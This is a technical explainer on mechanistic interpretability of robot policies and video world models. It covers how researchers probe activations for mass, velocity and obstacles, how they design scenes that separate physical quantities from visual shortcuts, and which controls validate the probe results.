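# Mechanistic interpretability of robot policies and world models: finding mass, velocity and obstacles, and testing for learned physics

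## Robot policies, world models and what it would mean for them to represent physics

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network's internal numbers represent and which of its parts turn an input into an output. Researchers developed most of its methods for language models and have only recently applied them to robots. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) cites only a handful of robot studies from the year before.

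Robot tasks involve quantities with known true values, which text mostly lacks. A ball has a mass and a velocity, an obstacle has a position, and a simulator can provide all of these precisely. A researcher can therefore ask whether a network that handles the ball well represents the ball's mass in some form, or only matches the scene to similar-looking scenes from training.

An embodied agent, such as a robot arm, senses a real or simulated environment and acts in it. Its policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps observations and instructions to actions. A world model is a network trained to predict how observations, or its own encodings of them, change over time, often given an action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains that people use the term "world model" inconsistently. Some reserve it for an explicit model of the environment's dynamics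 that a planner can run forward, while others apply it to any network whose internal representations capture predictive regularities. Interpretability researchers study both sorts.

### What goes in and what comes out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that already relates images to text. It takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a VLA with three parts. An image encoder cuts a single camera image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small projector maps those vectors into the input space of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which then produces the action as if it were text. An action consists of seven numbers. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin its own entry in the vocabulary,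 overwriting the 256 entries that the language model used least. They trained all three parts to imitate the actions in 970,000 recorded robot episodes.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA with a separate action head. The model takes images from several cameras, an instruction, and the robot's own configuration, such as its joint angles, gripper pose and base velocity. A backbone of about 2 billion parameters first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate". A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", then starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 50 successive actions, about one second of movement at 50 commands per second. Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0.5, now has more advanced models, but the weights of π0.5 are open, which is necessary for studying its internals, and Construction Physics notes that many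 people use it.

V-JEPA 2 is a predictive video encoder that turns video into a grid of vectors and controls nothing. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of every clip blanked out. The encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, a second network predicts the vectors of the missing parts, and training moves these predictions towards the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip. Pixel prediction would also require modelling details nobody could predict, such as the exact place of each leaf on a tree, when what matters is the path of a moving object.

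The same group then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on top of it, using under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, is an action-conditioned latent world model ("latent" because it works on encodings). It takes the encoding of the current frame, the state of the gripper and a proposed action, and predicts the next frame's encoding. To control the arm, a search procedure samples many action sequences and looks for one whose predicted outcome is close to the encoding of a goal picture. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new frame, and the search starts over. This is closed-loop operation, in which each action changes what the system observes next.

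The remaining type is the video diffusion transformer, which uses the network design behind language models to generate video by removing noise step by step from a compressed representation. At each step, the model takes in a noisy compressed video, often with a clean starting image, and its output is used to remove a little of the noise. After the last step, a decoder turns the result into frames. Cosmos is a model of this type with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 million hours of video. Assran and colleagues adapted it to robot data to compare it with their own model. Some researchers avoid diffusion models because the computation is spread over many denoising steps, which makes it hard to locate any particular part of it. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) gave this as their reason for working on encoders in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*.

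A model's inputs limit what it can infer about physics. A single image shows where an obstacle is but not how fast a ball is rolling. OpenVLA receives one image and no history, so any velocity in its activations has to be a guess from cues such as blur or the layout of the scene. π0.5 receives several images, but all from the same moment. It does receive the velocity of the robot's own base as an input, so finding that velocity in its activations would prove little. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so any information about motion has to arise in the predictor, not the encoder.

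Mass is even harder to determine, because cameras don't show it. It can be inferred from how an object behaves when something pushes, lifts or hits it. Until the input contains such an event, any system or person can at best estimate mass from the object's appearance.

### A ball rolls across a few frames

Suppose a video clip shows a ball rolling from left to right over 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels. V-JEPA 2 divides the clip into blocks that each span two frames and 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 blocks. Each block becomes a token, the unit a transformer operates on. Each token has a vector, which contains 1,408 numbers in the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder. The network processes the tokens in a series of layers. Each layer moves information between tokens, a step called attention, and also transforms each token separately. It adds its output to each token's existing vector,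 and this running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and token for a given input.

At the start, a block on the ball's edge holds only local information about a boundary between light and dark that shifts by a few pixels from one frame to the next, which may be enough to hint at speed. Later layers can combine blocks from different times, so that the activation at one token reflects the ball's position in both frame 2 and frame 10. If the network computes a velocity, the result must be somewhere in these vectors, but none of the 1,408 numbers is labeled.

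The search space is also large. According to *ROCKET* (2026), the language backbone of OpenVLA has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token, so each token produces more than 130,000 numbers across those layers. However, the researcher knows the truth about the scene. Joseph and colleagues rendered ball videos of this kind in a simulator, with straight paths at constant or changing speed, and recorded the true motion in pixels per frame.

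A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a known quantity, such as a ball's speed, from activations. If it predicts the quantity better than the stated baselines on held-out videos, the quantity is decodable.

A feature is one direction in activation space that researchers treat as a candidate unit of meaning. For example, Swann and colleagues found features in π0.5 that become active across many different episodes when the robot grasps and carries objects. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, so it can find features nobody thought to look for, but researchers must then work out what those features represent.

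Probes and autoencoders only read activations. Steering adds or changes a direction in the activations while the model runs, to test whether the output changes as predicted. For example, adding a direction for "faster" should make the ball travel further in the predicted frames. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. One could run the model on a slow ball and a fast one, copy a single activation from the fast run into the slow run, and check whether the output for the slow ball now resembles that for the fast one.

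A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identified computation. For the ball, the circuit might consist of a few attention components that compare the ball's positions at two times, plus the later components that use the difference.

### Possible and impossible videos

Speed is a number, but some physical knowledge is easier to test with a yes-or-no question. Several experiments use a design from *IntPhys* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), which took it from research on infants. Babies look longer at events that should not happen, and psychologists interpret this as a sign that the event violated their expectations. IntPhys requires a model to give each whole clip a plausibility score, which can be as simple as the model's prediction error, inverted so that larger errors give lower scores.

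The clips come in sets of four. In one scenario, each clip opens with one or two objects, a screen rises until it hides them completely, and one or two objects are there when it comes down. The four clips cover every combination: the number of objects stays the same in the two possible clips and changes in the two impossible ones. Taken together, the possible clips contain exactly the same frames, pixel for pixel, as the impossible ones, so only the order of the frames distinguishes them. A model passes a set if the possible clips together score higher than the impossible ones. Besides object permanence, there are blocks for shape constancy (a rigid object keeps its shape) and continuity (an object cannot jump from one place to another), each with 18 scenarios of varying difficulty.

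The training set contains only possible events because, as *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains, a model trained on impossible videos might learn to identify them by a statistical feature unrelated to plausibility. Interpretability work often lacks this safeguard. Joseph and colleagues trained probes on labelled pairs of possible and impossible clips, so they relied entirely on the matched pixels in each pair to rule out such superficial cues.

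Models have improved since 2018, and *IntPhys 2* (2025) calls the original benchmark saturated. The new version keeps the sets of four videos, two possible and two impossible, and adds moving cameras and more complex scenes. It has 1,416 videos in total. Researchers still use the original benchmark to study models' internals, partly because its events are simple. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applies it to video diffusion models and points out that many of the violations happen out of sight, so tracking visible motion is not enough to detect them.

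However, a good score is only limited evidence that a model represents physics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) argues that benchmark results alone do not fully separate sensitivity to physical structure from generic modelling of how videos unfold over time. None of the three IntPhys blocks involves mass or requires a model to estimate the value of a speed, so a model could pass all three without being able to predict how hard a ball will hit.

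### Three claims and one shortcut

"The model represents mass" can mean at least three things: that someone can read the mass from the activations, that the model uses the mass to produce its output, or, most ambitiously, that the model has learned the law that relates mass to other quantities, such as force and acceleration. People easily shift from one meaning to another, but each requires different evidence.

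*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) states the standard caution that linear probes measure what a fixed readout can decode, not what the model uses. A decodable quantity may also have been present in the model's input. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) notes that the noisy input to video diffusion transformers already carries some physical signal, and so uses that input as a baseline for its probes.

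A model can also use a quantity without representing any physical law. A robot that slows down whenever a speed signal passes a threshold uses speed, but it need not represent anything like "distance equals speed times time".

All three claims are open to the same kind of mistake, because a network may rely on a visual shortcut, a cue in appearance that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the physical quantity itself. For example, a policy might set the force with which an arm lifts wooden cubes. If all the cubes in training are made of the same wood, at 500 kilograms per cubic metre, the heavy ones are always the large ones. A cube with 10 cm sides weighs half a kilogram and takes about 5 newtons to hold up, and one with 20 cm sides weighs 4 kilograms and takes about 39 newtons. A network that has learned to register only size could therefore set the right force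 for every cube in training.

Because size determines mass in this collection of cubes, a probe trained to predict mass from the policy's activations will do very well, even on held-out cubes. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes the arm pull harder, which shows that the policy relies on this signal. But the signal encodes size, so neither result shows that the policy represents mass.

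The force needed to hold up a cube is F = mg, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A cube with density ρ and side length s has mass m = ρs³, so F = ρgs³. If all the cubes have the same density, a network that has fitted force to side length will follow this law exactly without representing mass. It will even lift a 15 cm cube correctly if it was trained only on smaller and larger ones. Someone who saw this might well conclude that the policy had learned how weight behaves.

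If the policy is then given a 20 cm block of foam that weighs 200 grams, it applies 39 newtons where 2 would be enough, and the block flies upwards. If it is given a 10 cm cube of steel that weighs nearly 8 kilograms, it applies too little force and the cube stays on the table. Both objects are out-of-distribution tests because they combine size and mass in ways that were absent from training. Testing on more wooden cubes would not have revealed the problem, even if the policy had a higher success rate on them. Training did not go wrong in any obvious sense, because a network that used size would match the demonstrations just as well as one that used mass.

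This is why the difference matters to anyone who has to predict what a robot will do somewhere new. Swann and colleagues cite tests in which policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks, almost always failed once the testers systematically changed the scenes. By contrast, π0.5 put away dishes and laundry when Black and colleagues ran it in three real homes that were not in its training data. In mock homes, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

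Ordinary crockery and clothes probably weigh about as much as their appearance suggests, so a policy could handle them successfully by tracking either mass or size. It may not need to track either, because π0.5 outputs only target positions, and the simple controllers that move the arm to them push harder when it lags behind. A kettle that looks the same full and empty would be a better test, and someone who knew which signal the policy relied on could predict what would happen when the arm picked it up.

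## Choosing the quantity and building scenes that separate it from appearance

Before looking for mass in a network's activations, researchers should check that the network's input contains information about mass. If two objects of different mass produce identical input, their activations will also be identical, and no analysis of the activations can distinguish the objects.

### What each quantity leaves in the video

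A single frame shows an object's position and its apparent size. To judge its real size, an observer also needs the camera's position or a visible floor that the object stands on, because a small cube near the camera can cover the same pixels as a large one further away.

Estimating velocity takes at least two frames, and estimating acceleration takes at least three. In *Learning to Identify Physical Parameters from Video Using Differentiable Physics*, Kandukuri, Achterhold and colleagues (2020) estimated velocity from three images, because a collision can happen between two. Gravity can be estimated from the acceleration of an object in free fall, but video gives that acceleration in pixels per second squared, and converting it to metres per second squared requires a known length. In *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which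 equations of motion have this problem. Under their assumptions, video of a swinging pendulum is enough to determine both its damping and its natural frequency. For a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches, the strength of the stiffening can't be determined until somebody measures one real distance in the scene.

"Obstacle" can mean several quantities, so the researcher has to pick one as the label. Occupancy is whether a patch of floor or cell of space contains something solid. One frame is usually enough to determine it, except behind other objects. Distance is the number of metres to the nearest surface in the direction of travel. Time to contact is that distance divided by the closing speed, so a robot 2 metres from a box and approaching at 0.5 m/s has 4 seconds left. It can be estimated from video even when the distance and speed are unknown. If the box's image is 100 pixels wide and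 growing by 25 pixels per second, 100/25 again gives 4 seconds. A "blocked route" label records whether the robot can get past to its goal, which depends on the robot as well as the scene. A 60 cm gap is open to a robot 50 cm wide and closed to one 70 cm wide, although both may receive the same image.

In ordinary scenes these labels are usually correlated, so a probe trained on one may be detecting another. Varying the approach speed separates distance from time to contact, since a box 1 metre away is 4 seconds from contact at 0.25 m/s but 2 seconds at 0.5 m/s. Placing a box beside the route separates occupancy from obstruction, because the box takes up floor space without blocking the robot. Accuracy can be misleading for occupancy, because if 95% of the cells are empty, a probe that always predicts "empty" is 95% accurate.

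Friction and stiffness, like mass, show only when something acts on the object, and even then video may not be enough to determine them. *Interactive Perception* (2016) gives the example of a robot watching someone push a sphere on a table. The robot can learn little about the sphere's weight unless it knows how hard the person pushed.

### Why the push has to be known

An impulse is a force multiplied by the time it acts, and it equals the change in an object's momentum. An impulse of 0.6 N·s therefore sets a resting 1 kg object moving at 0.6 m/s and a 2 kg object at 0.3 m/s. If both then slow down according to v(t) = v(0)e^(−γt), with γ = 0.5 per second, they are moving at about 0.22 and 0.11 m/s after two seconds. Each has lost 63% of its speed, so we can estimate γ from the decay but not the mass.

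The jump in speed at contact does depend on mass, but an observer can infer the mass from it only if the impulse is known. An object that goes from rest to 0.3 m/s could weigh 2 kg and have received 0.6 N·s, or weigh 1 kg and have received 0.3 N·s. The observer can get the impulse from a force sensor, or from the recoil of whatever struck the object if the mass of the striking body is known.

Friction adds another unknown. A force F pushing a block of mass m along a flat surface accelerates it at F/m − μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 6-newton push accelerates both a 1 kg block with μ = 0.3 and a 1.5 kg block with μ = 0.1 at about 3 m/s². Kandukuri and colleagues either fixed one of the two values while their network learned the other, or added a second block of known mass. Pushing the block twice with different known forces would also work, because subtracting one equation from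 the other removes the friction term. If the block slides freely down a slope, mass cancels out and only μ can be recovered.

Slow pushing cannot separate mass from friction, because the force only balances friction, μmg, and so depends on the product of the mass and the friction coefficient. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) describes an earlier method that got this product nearly right and predicted slow pushes accurately, even though its separate values for mass and friction could be far from the truth. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't prove that a system has worked out the mass.

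Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Physics from Video* that, under controlled filming conditions, one passive video of an object whose swings gradually die away can determine both coefficients of its equation of motion. An object that settles without swinging requires three different trajectories. For a weight on a spring, however, the coefficients are stiffness divided by mass and damping divided by mass, so doubling all three quantities leaves the video unchanged.

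### PokeWorld

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PokeWorld, a simulated environment in which they could measure what the sensors reveal before testing what a network had learned. A robot finger pushes a round object around a two-dimensional arena for 64 steps of 0.05 seconds each. For each episode, the simulator draws a new mass (0.5 to 3), drag coefficient (0.5 to 4) and contact stiffness (500 to 6,000), none of which changes how the object looks.

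The object's velocity v follows m dv/dt = f − γmv, plus a force from the walls, where f is the contact force. The drag term contains m, so a gliding object slows at the rate γ whatever its mass. The contact force is k·d^(3/2), where k is the stiffness and d is the overlap between finger and object. A stiffer object produces a higher, briefer peak of force but moves almost the same way afterward. To isolate each effect, the researchers replayed episodes with the same starting state and actions but one parameter changed. For drag, they launched the object and left the finger at rest, and for mass and stiffness, the finger struck a resting object and withdrew.

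The observations are greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, proprioception (the finger's own position and velocity) and touch. Touch includes the peak force within each step, because averaging over the step would erase the spike that reveals stiffness.

The researchers then trained a small recurrent network to predict the true parameters from 16-step windows. On windows with contact, using the finger's commands and the object's trajectory extracted from the images, the network reached an R² of 0.41 for mass, 0.14 for drag and −0.03 for stiffness, which is no better than guessing the mean. Adding touch and proprioception raised these values to 0.71, 0.41 and 0.78. The gain for mass makes sense because touch supplies the missing impulse. Drag stayed low because a window with contact rarely contains a free glide. On pure glides, images alone gave an R² of 0.99 for drag.

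Tan and colleagues then trained world models with about five million parameters each on 4,000 episodes. The models predict encodings of future observations under given actions, much as V-JEPA 2-AC does, and differ in which streams they receive and which they have to predict. The team fitted linear probes on another 1,600 episodes and tested them on 800 more. The table gives R² on windows with contact.

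| Input | Prediction target | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Encodings only | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, proprioception | Encodings only | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Encodings, proprioception | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Encodings, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Encodings, touch, proprioception | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, touch, proprioception | Encodings, touch, proprioception | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
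| Supervised network on all three streams | True parameters | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Touch input did not improve the probe's R² for stiffness unless the model also had to predict touch. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. They reason that stiffness hardly affects where the object goes, so representing it helps the model predict the force peak but not future images. When they reduced the weight of contact frames in the touch objective in stages, the probe's R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then 0.10, then 0.00.

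The supervised results show what one particular network achieved, so another model can exceed them. A world model that received only images reached 0.47 for stiffness, where the supervised network had scored −0.03 without touch or proprioception. One likely reason is that the supervised network was given only the object's trajectory, while the world model's images also showed the finger rebounding. For mass, the supervised network scored 0.71 and the linear probe 0.29, so the sensors carried much more information than the probe could read from the activations, though the model hadn't necessarily discarded the rest.

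For example, the probe recovered drag from the last world model in the table much better on pure glides than on contact windows, though still well below 0.99. Yet as drag increased, that model's predicted glide distances shortened at 1.04 times the true rate. The researchers also trained a variant with extra targets that made the parameters easier to read. A probe recovered drag from this variant almost perfectly on glides, but the variant wrongly predicted longer glides for higher drag.

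Mass became more readable in that variant too, rising from 0.10 to 0.48 at the start of a test push. But the predicted effect of the push varied with mass at only 23% of the true rate, and the prediction error did not fall. The output stage was partly responsible. When Tan and colleagues froze the variant and trained a new output stage directly on the difference a push makes, instead of on future encodings, the error fell from 0.34 to 0.19.

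How far ahead a model predicts also matters. In one image-only setting, a model that predicted just the next step scored 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these scores to 0.90 and 0.35. A small difference in velocity hardly changes the next frame, but it noticeably changes the object's position 16 steps later.

The pattern for touch recurred on RH20T, a set of real robot recordings. It has no labels for mass or stiffness, so the researchers probed for the force at the wrist. Probing an untrained network that received the force as an input already gave a score of 0.91, because the signal passed through it. Training the network to predict only encodings lowered the score to −0.16, while adding force to the targets kept it at 0.88. PokeWorld is two-dimensional and its models are tiny, and Tan and colleagues accept that larger models may score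 higher without special targets.

### Matched pairs and what they can hide

Matched pairs are useful because any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the one parameter that changed. *Physion++* (2023) applies the idea to longer videos. Each video first shows an event that reveals a hidden property, followed by a prediction phase. The paired videos look identical in the first frame of that phase but end differently. In the version for mass, as *PhysMind* (2026) describes it, a ball rolls into an object, and the collision reveals the object's mass. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects move to new places, and whether two objects later touch depends on that mass. Without the curtain, the first event would often leave the scene unusable for a second test, for example because a domino had already fallen.

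A pair can fail because the scenes also differ in something visible, for instance if the simulator draws new lighting for every run. Comparing the frames from before contact pixel by pixel reveals such differences. A probe on the activations from before contact also reveals them if it does better than chance.

A pair can also fail because the parameter makes no difference to the outcome. In *CALIPER*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) audited their earlier benchmark, which covered four tasks and five properties. In 13 of the 20 combinations, changing the property moved the simulated outcome by less than 0.0001. Some objects were in free fall, where neither mass nor friction matters. The simulator had also discarded an invalid setting for rigidity, so every "rigid" and "deformable" pair contained two identical scenes. Any sensitivity a model appears to show in these combinations is noise. Running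 the simulator without a model is enough to find such combinations.

### Breaking the link between mass and everything that varies with it

To separate mass from size and colour, the designer samples each object's mass, size and colour independently. Among the wooden cubes from the previous section, a large cube would then be as likely to be light as heavy, and a probe that reads only size would score about zero for mass. However, many of these objects are unlike anything in ordinary training data, so a model that makes a sensible guess from size will look worse than it would on ordinary objects, such as those in a kitchen.

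Even when size and colour are independent of mass, a probe for mass may only detect speed. If every object in a dataset starts at rest and receives the same impulse of 0.6 N·s, its mass is always 0.6 divided by its speed after contact. Varying the impulse fixes this, because a light object and a heavy one can then both move at 0.3 m/s.

In CALIPER, Mehta and Baviskar drew size, shape and colour independently of mass and friction. Two clips show a puck of fixed mass striking a box at known speeds and how far the box slides each time. A third clip stops at the moment of contact, and a linear readout on a frozen encoder's output predicts how far the box will slide. The third clip alone gave an R² of about 0.49 in every case, slightly below the 0.52 from the puck's speed alone, so the box's appearance was not helping the prediction. Adding the first two clips raised R² to between 0.98 and 1.00.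 Replacing them with clips of another box removed the gain, which shows that the readout relied on that box's history.

This design did not separate a good encoder from a useless one, even though it looks well controlled. Among eight representations, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.995, raw pixels 0.996 and an image network with random weights 0.977. With a fixed camera, the distance a box slides is a distance in pixels, which almost any encoding preserves. The researchers then changed the camera position, lighting, floor colour and background objects for every clip. V-JEPA 2 still scored 0.974, while the random network fell to 0.476, and the footage of the box did nothing to improve its score. A scene is too easy if a trained network, an untrained one and raw pixels all get nearly the same high score.

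Even in the harder scene, a good prediction does not have to involve mass itself. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that the readout relied on how far the box had slid before, a single number that depends on both mass and friction.

### Simulated and filmed labels

A simulator can supply as many exact values as a researcher needs, and it lets the researcher change one while holding the rest fixed. Filmed scenes test whether a result holds under real lighting, cameras and materials. *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for elasticity, viscosity and friction, using 10,000 simulated training videos and 100 real test videos for each property. The researchers trained a small readout on frozen V-JEPA 2 activations. For elasticity, its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.89 on simulated videos like those in training,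 0.65 when lighting, viewpoint and colour changed, and 0.37 on real clips. For friction, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.21 on real clips, then rose to 0.73 after further training on real videos of other objects and surfaces. A conventional method that tracked the objects reached 0.87 for elasticity and 0.83 for friction on the real clips, so the clips contained the information needed to estimate both.

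Real footage can also bring back shortcuts that a simulator removes. When Zhan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two videos showed the thicker liquid, it scored 0.63 on simulated pairs, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.99 on real ones. They suspect that such models recognise the type of liquid, such as coffee or maple syrup, instead of judging how it flows.

Labels for real scenes vary in quality. Zhan and colleagues measured friction with a spring gauge, which is independent of the video, but estimated elasticity from bounce heights they marked by hand in YouTube clips. For damping, *IRIS* (2026) fits a value to the tracked motion in one reference clip and uses it for all ten clips of that setting. A probe that matches such a label also matches any errors in the tracking. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) time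 events from the gripper's path. They acknowledge that this would miss an object slipping from the robot's grasp if the gripper's path stayed the same.

### Splitting and counting by episode

Mass stays constant throughout an episode, so all its frames have the same label. If frames are shuffled and then divided between the training and test sets, the probe can recognise an episode from its background or the object's starting point and recall the mass. PokeWorld's windows last 16 steps and start every 8, so neighbouring windows also share half their frames. Keeping each episode entirely in one set prevents this, and if the score then collapses, the earlier score came from recognising episodes. Some claims need a stricter split that holds out whole tasks. On one of the robots in RH20T, the force readout scored 0.87 on new episodes of familiar tasks and 0.56 on tasks the model had not seen.

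The same reasoning applies to sample size. PokeWorld's 4,000 training episodes contain 256,000 frames but only 4,000 independent values of mass. A linear probe on a V-JEPA 2 activation has more than 1,400 adjustable parameters, enough to fit the masses of 1,000 episodes perfectly even if the activations are noise. A probe that overfits in this way scores near-perfectly on the training episodes and around zero on new ones. A small sample can also put models in the wrong order. In CALIPER's simple scene, the video encoder VideoMAE scored 0.931 and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.876 with 75 training episodes, but they were level with the full set. In the varied scene, V-JEPA 2 scored higher at every sample size.

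## Reading physical quantities from activations with probes

Once the scenes and labels are ready, fitting a probe is mostly ordinary statistics. The researcher runs the frozen network on each video, saves the activations, and looks for a weighted sum of them that predicts the label on new videos. Interpreting a good score is harder, because a probe can score well for several reasons other than what the network has learned.

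### From activations to a score

A video encoder such as V-JEPA 2 processes a clip in one pass, so the researcher can record the activations from every layer. Because a video diffusion transformer takes noisy input, the researcher compresses the labelled video, mixes in a chosen amount of random noise, runs a single denoising step and records the activations.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens a probe reads. Wan 2.1, an openly available video diffusion transformer, divides a clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels into 32,760 tokens, each with thousands of numbers. A probe with a separate weight for every number would have well over 100 million weights, and there may be only 200 videos to fit them to. Researchers therefore usually pool the activations, which means averaging them over many tokens. Averaging over all tokens is simplest, but a ball that covers 1% of them then contributes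 only 1% of the average. Averaging over just the tokens on the ball avoids this, but the researcher has to know where the ball is. A simulator provides its position, while real footage would require tracking.

The usual probe is a ridge regression. Let hᵢ be the pooled activation for video i and yᵢ the true value, such as the ball's speed. The fit chooses a list of weights w and a constant b that minimise

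Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. With more features than videos, many choices of w would make this error zero, including ones that fit pure noise. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Before fitting, the researcher rescales every feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Both the rescaling and the choice of λ must use only the training videos, or information about the test videos leaks into the fit.

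On the test videos, with predictions ŷᵢ and mean true value ȳ, the score is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Suppose a probe predicts the speeds of three test balls rolling at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 m/s. Predictions of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11 m/s give an R² of 0.94. Predictions of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24 m/s give an R² of −6, even though each is exactly twice the true speed. R² has no lower limit, so a probe can track a quantity closely and still get a very low score.

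### What each control catches

Shuffling the labels checks for flaws in the probing procedure, such as leakage between the training and test sets. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues randomly reassigned the true values among their videos, refitted every probe, and repeated this 50 times. The mean R² was −0.056, slightly below zero because a probe fitted to noise predicts worse than the mean does. If frames from one video had ended up in both the training and test sets, the shuffled score would have been well above zero, because the probe could have recalled each video's false label. Shuffling can't reveal whether a probe relies on a visual shortcut, because it also breaks the link between the label and the shortcut.

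Fitting the same kind of probe to the model's input shows how much a linear readout can recover without the network. Fitting it to an untrained network, with the same design but random weights, shows how much comes from the design alone. Attention with random weights still mixes information between frames, and a wide random layer gives a linear probe more combinations of the input to use. Tan and colleagues' untrained network had a high wrist-force score, which shows why this control is needed.

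Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced them for language models in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe that predicts them correctly in new sentences must have memorised each word's label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the real-task and control-task scores "selectivity". A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has low selectivity, so its 95% is weak evidence that the activations encode the property being probed. With videos, one could assign a random speed to each floor texture and test whether the probe learns it. Shuffled labels don't test this, because they leave no consistent link between texture and speed for the probe to memorise.

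A linear probe has little capacity to memorise in this way, but it can miss information that is there. Suppose the activations for the object-permanence clips in IntPhys contain the number of objects before the screen rises, n₁, and the number after it comes down, n₂. The event is possible if the two are equal. A linear probe computes a·n₁ + b·n₂, so its scores add up to 3a + 3b for both the possible clips (1 then 1, and 2 then 2) and the impossible clips (1 then 2, and 2 then 1). No choice of a and b gives the possible clips a higher average score. A probe with one hidden layer can succeed by comparing the two counts, but this doesn't show that the network compares them.

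### Three video generators and a rolling ball

Kneifl and colleagues used most of these controls on three openly available diffusion transformers: Wan 2.1 with 14 billion parameters, CogVideoX-1.5 with 5 billion and Open-Sora 2.0 with 11 billion. Each takes the first frame of a video and generates the rest. The researchers simulated 200 videos each of a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air. In the flight videos, gravity ranges from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², about a fiftieth of Earth's, so that the ball stays in the air for the whole clip.

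They recorded activations at six noise levels. At the noisiest, −40 decibels, the noise has 10,000 times the power of the signal, and at 0 decibels the two have equal power. For the input baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the noisy compressed video together with the clean first frame. They split the videos into five groups and tested each probe on every group in turn, after fitting it on the other four.

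The table gives R² at 0 decibels, averaged over ten layers. The probes read a disk of tokens around each object, with a radius 1.5 times the object's. In each cell, the first number is for the activations and the second is for the input.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (rolling) | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Gravity (flight) | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
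| Launch angle (flight) | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
| Angle between the balls' paths (collision) | 0.54 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Total momentum (collision) | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Mass (rolling) | 0.96 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.57 |

The mass scores don't show that these models represent mass. Every ball has the same density, so its mass follows from its radius, as with the wooden cubes in the first section. The researchers fixed the density so that a ball's momentum could be worked out from the video. Probes for radius score between 0.95 and 0.99, and a probe that reads only radius would also do well on mass.

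The mass row also shows how much the input baseline depends on pooling. When the probe averages over the disk, Wan's activations score 0.68 higher than the input. When it averages over all tokens, the activations still score 0.96, but the input rises to 0.93. The disk grows with the ball, so averaging over it removes most of the evidence of the ball's size that the input contains.

This matters for the paper's main conclusion that the transformers construct physical information instead of carrying it over from the input. The strongest evidence is at −40 decibels, where the input baseline is at chance but probes on Wan and CogVideoX already recover the rolling ball's motion. However, a network computes its activations from its input and its fixed weights, so anything about the video that a probe finds in the activations must also be in the input in some form. The experiment shows that the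 transformer makes this information much easier for a linear probe to read. That is still interesting because a later layer can then use the information with little further computation. Kneifl and colleagues did not include an untrained network, which would show how much of the gain comes from training.

Their results on where the information is located are more convincing. The disk covers only 1–2% of the tokens, yet for the rolling and flying balls it gives better scores than using all the tokens. For gravity in Wan, the score is 0.92 with the disk and 0.13 with all tokens. To test whether any small region would do as well, the researchers placed a disk of the same size elsewhere in the frame. A disk that stayed in one place scored much lower. One that mirrored the ball's movement still carried some information about direction, presumably because its own path revealed the direction.

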